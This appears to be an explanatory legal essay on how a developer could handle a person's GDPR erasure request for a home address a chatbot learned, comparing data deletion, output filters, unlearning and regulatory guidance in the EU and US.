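To have her data erased, Clara needs one of the legal grounds in Article 17. Developers who scrape the web usually rely on "legitimate interest", which allows them to process personal data without consent unless people's interests outweigh the developer's. Clara can object to this under Article 21. The developer must then stop processing the data and erase it unless it shows compelling grounds to continue, which would probably be hard to do for a private person's address.

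The developer has several ways to respond.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves in the current weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the newsletter and its copies from the training data | Later models cannot learn the address from those pages | Whatever the model has already learned |
| Filter the chatbot's answers | Most users no longer see the address | Whatever the model has already learned |
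| Edit the model | The model gives another answer to the edited question | Possibly the old address, reachable in other ways |
| Apply an unlearning method | The model stops giving the address in answer to ordinary questions | Often enough to recover the address |
| Leave the pages out of the next training run | The new model learns nothing from those pages | No change, if the old model stays in use |

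Editing is awkward here because any real address the developer substituted for Clara's would be wrong for her and might belong to somebody else. Training the model to decline the question would avoid this, but might only suppress the address without removing it.

Deletion from the training data is the easiest step to verify, though the developer has to delete all four copies. It also has to keep the newsletter from being collected again if its software revisits the club's website next year. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list, through which people identify themselves on particular websites so that developers can exclude their data, even before the first collection. It also gives public directories of names, addresses and contact details as an example of what developers could leave out altogether, since people may not realise how accessible their entries are. Leaving them out would protect people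 who never think of making a request.

The EDPB concedes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. Its most detailed advice covers only the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation. If such data appears in an answer despite the developer's precautions, the EDPB advises the developer to act immediately, for instance by strengthening its filters. In the longer term, it advises developers to consider unlearning, which could replace filters or retraining if it becomes able to guarantee deletion.

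A home address does not normally belong to these categories, so this advice does not directly apply to Clara's developer. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, praises the EDPB for admitting that models cannot easily unlearn, but complains that its requirements do not always reflect this. The guidelines are also not final, because the EDPB's consultation on them closed only on 30 October 2026.

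For ordinary personal data, the CNIL says that a developer who still has the training data should consider deleting the person's data and retraining the model. The developer can handle many requests in one periodic retraining. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts other measures, including output filters, if the developer can show that they are effective and robust. It also expects developers to give users improved versions of a model. This works for business customers under contract, but not for unknown users who have downloaded published weights.

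The developer could defensibly respond to Clara within the deadline by deleting the four pages, adding her to an opt-out list, stopping the chatbot from revealing her address, and telling her when the model will be replaced. Before releasing the new model, the developer should ask it about her address, in case a fifth copy was missed.

### Can hiding an answer count as erasure?

The GDPR does not define erasure, so a developer could argue that stopping a model from outputting personal data is enough. The closest precedent is *Google Spain* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could have to remove links from the results of a search for someone's name, even when the linked pages stayed online and were lawful. People could still find those pages with other search terms. If that was enough to protect the person, a chatbot that no longer gives out someone's address might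 seem to offer similar protection.

The comparison is imperfect because Google did not control the newspaper's website, whereas a developer controls its own weights. The EDPB relies on a later search engine case, *GC and Others*, but only for special categories of data that a developer collected unintentionally. Even then, the developer's activity must resemble that of a search engine. The EDPB also warns against treating the judgment as a general exemption.

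In 2018, Austria's data protection authority ruled that a company could erase data by removing its connection to a person, without destroying the data. This gives some further support to suppression, but the company had to ensure that nobody could restore the connection without disproportionate effort. An ordinary filter would fail that test because the developer can switch it off.

The joint body of Germany's data protection authorities took the opposite view in its May 2024 guidance on AI, saying that filtering outputs does not generally amount to erasure under Article 17 because the data that produces the output may still be available to the model in a form that relates to a person. It accepted that filters can help protect people's rights. In July 2025, Germany's federal commissioner opened a consultation on personal data that language models memorize, which gathered views but did not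 approve any particular technique.

The wording of the GDPR also favours the German position. Article 18 contains a separate right to "restriction", which Clara can use while the developer checks whether her birth date is accurate. Recital 67 lists "making the selected personal data unavailable to users" as one way to restrict data, which describes an output filter well. The law would hardly need a separate right to restriction if hiding data were the same as erasing it.

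A filter must also store some of the information it protects, such as Clara Weiss's name if it is to block every answer about her. If 50 people share that name, the filter also blocks answers about the other 49, including the novelist, who may want readers to find her. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people have. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also stopped at "Brian Hood", the name of an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely said was convicted of bribery.

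The developer could block only answers that contain both Clara's name and her address, which would leave answers about the novelist unblocked. But the filter would have to store the address, and it could miss a description such as "the yellow house opposite the tennis club". Storing a hash, a code computed from the text, would only partly help, because anyone who obtained the list could hash every address in Graz and look for a match. A simple hash would also fail to recognise the same address written in a different order.

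To stop a model from revealing personal data, the CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have made requests. A rule against giving out private individuals' home addresses protects Clara without listing her, and it also protects her neighbours. The chatbot still has to determine who is a private individual, and the rule would not correct a wrong birth date for Clara.

Whether suppression fully answers a request depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data. The Hamburg authority argues that they don't, in which case the developer only has to deal with the output. If they do, a filter leaves Clara's address in the weights, and the German authorities have the stronger legal case. A filter is still worth using in the meantime, since a stranger is much more likely to ask the chatbot for her address than to attack its weights.

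### If the training itself was unlawful

Clara might argue that the developer had no right to train on her data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says regulators can respond to unlawful training with a fine, a temporary limit on processing, or an order to erase the data concerned. If erasing only part of the dataset is impossible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order has to be proportionate, and regulators can consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

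How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data. If the same developer uses it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects that use. A different company should make reasonable checks before deploying the model, such as whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the law. The Hamburg authority is more lenient and thinks customers may lawfully use a model that was trained unlawfully.

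The best-known European penalty in this area is the €15 million fine against OpenAI that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced in December 2024. The fine was based partly on a finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign, but it did not order OpenAI to delete a model. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the question remains unsettled and other regulators have little precedent to follow.

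### Deletion in the United States

US regulators have ordered companies to delete models, although these were much smaller than ChatGPT's. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

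These orders make it unnecessary to find one person's data in the weights, because everything trained on the data is deleted. They are meant to deprive a company of what it gained by collecting data unlawfully, and an individual cannot trigger one just by asking for erasure. A regulator would probably find it much harder to justify deleting a general-purpose model that millions of people use.

Under California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A Californian developer therefore cannot rely on the argument that its model contains only numbers. To delete personal information under state regulations, a business must permanently erase it from its existing systems, de-identify it or aggregate it, and an output filter does none of these.

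But California's right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the state's privacy law excludes much publicly available information. If Clara lived in Sacramento and had typed her address into a chatbot whose developer then trained on her chats, she would have a strong claim. Her claim would be weaker if the developer had scraped the address from a club newsletter. The GDPR protects her in both cases, even though it never mentions AI models.

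### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have amended the definition of personal data so that information does not count as personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. Another would have added an article on using legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI.

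The Council, which represents the member states' governments, soon dropped the new definition. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that it was missing from a draft dated 20 February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October keeps the current definition. Under that position, developers who want to argue that a model is anonymous in their hands would still have to rely on case law such as *EDPS v SRB*.

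The Council changed its position on AI training. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a draft of 15 April that rejected the Commission's proposed article, but the Council's October position contains a similar one. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would allow developers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they build or run an AI system. The use of that basis for training is currently disputed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that people would keep a right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the AI provisions a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

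None of this is law yet. The Council can begin negotiations only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 privacy amendments tabled by members of the Parliament. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the Parliament's political camps as still far apart. The part of the package that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July, but it does not affect Clara's requests.

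An earlier draft of the Council's position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, addresses memorized data in a recital on special categories of data that end up in a model unintentionally. Under the recital, a developer that finds such data should remove it. If removal is technically impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for instance because it would mean re-engineering the model, the developer should keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. It should also document why it could not remove the data and show that these safeguards work.

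The recital would let developers suppress data instead of removing it, but only as a fallback and only for special categories of personal data. If the chatbot had revealed that Clara has epilepsy, the developer could have invoked the recital. No such provision covers her home address, so the developer would still have to argue that a filter satisfies Article 17.
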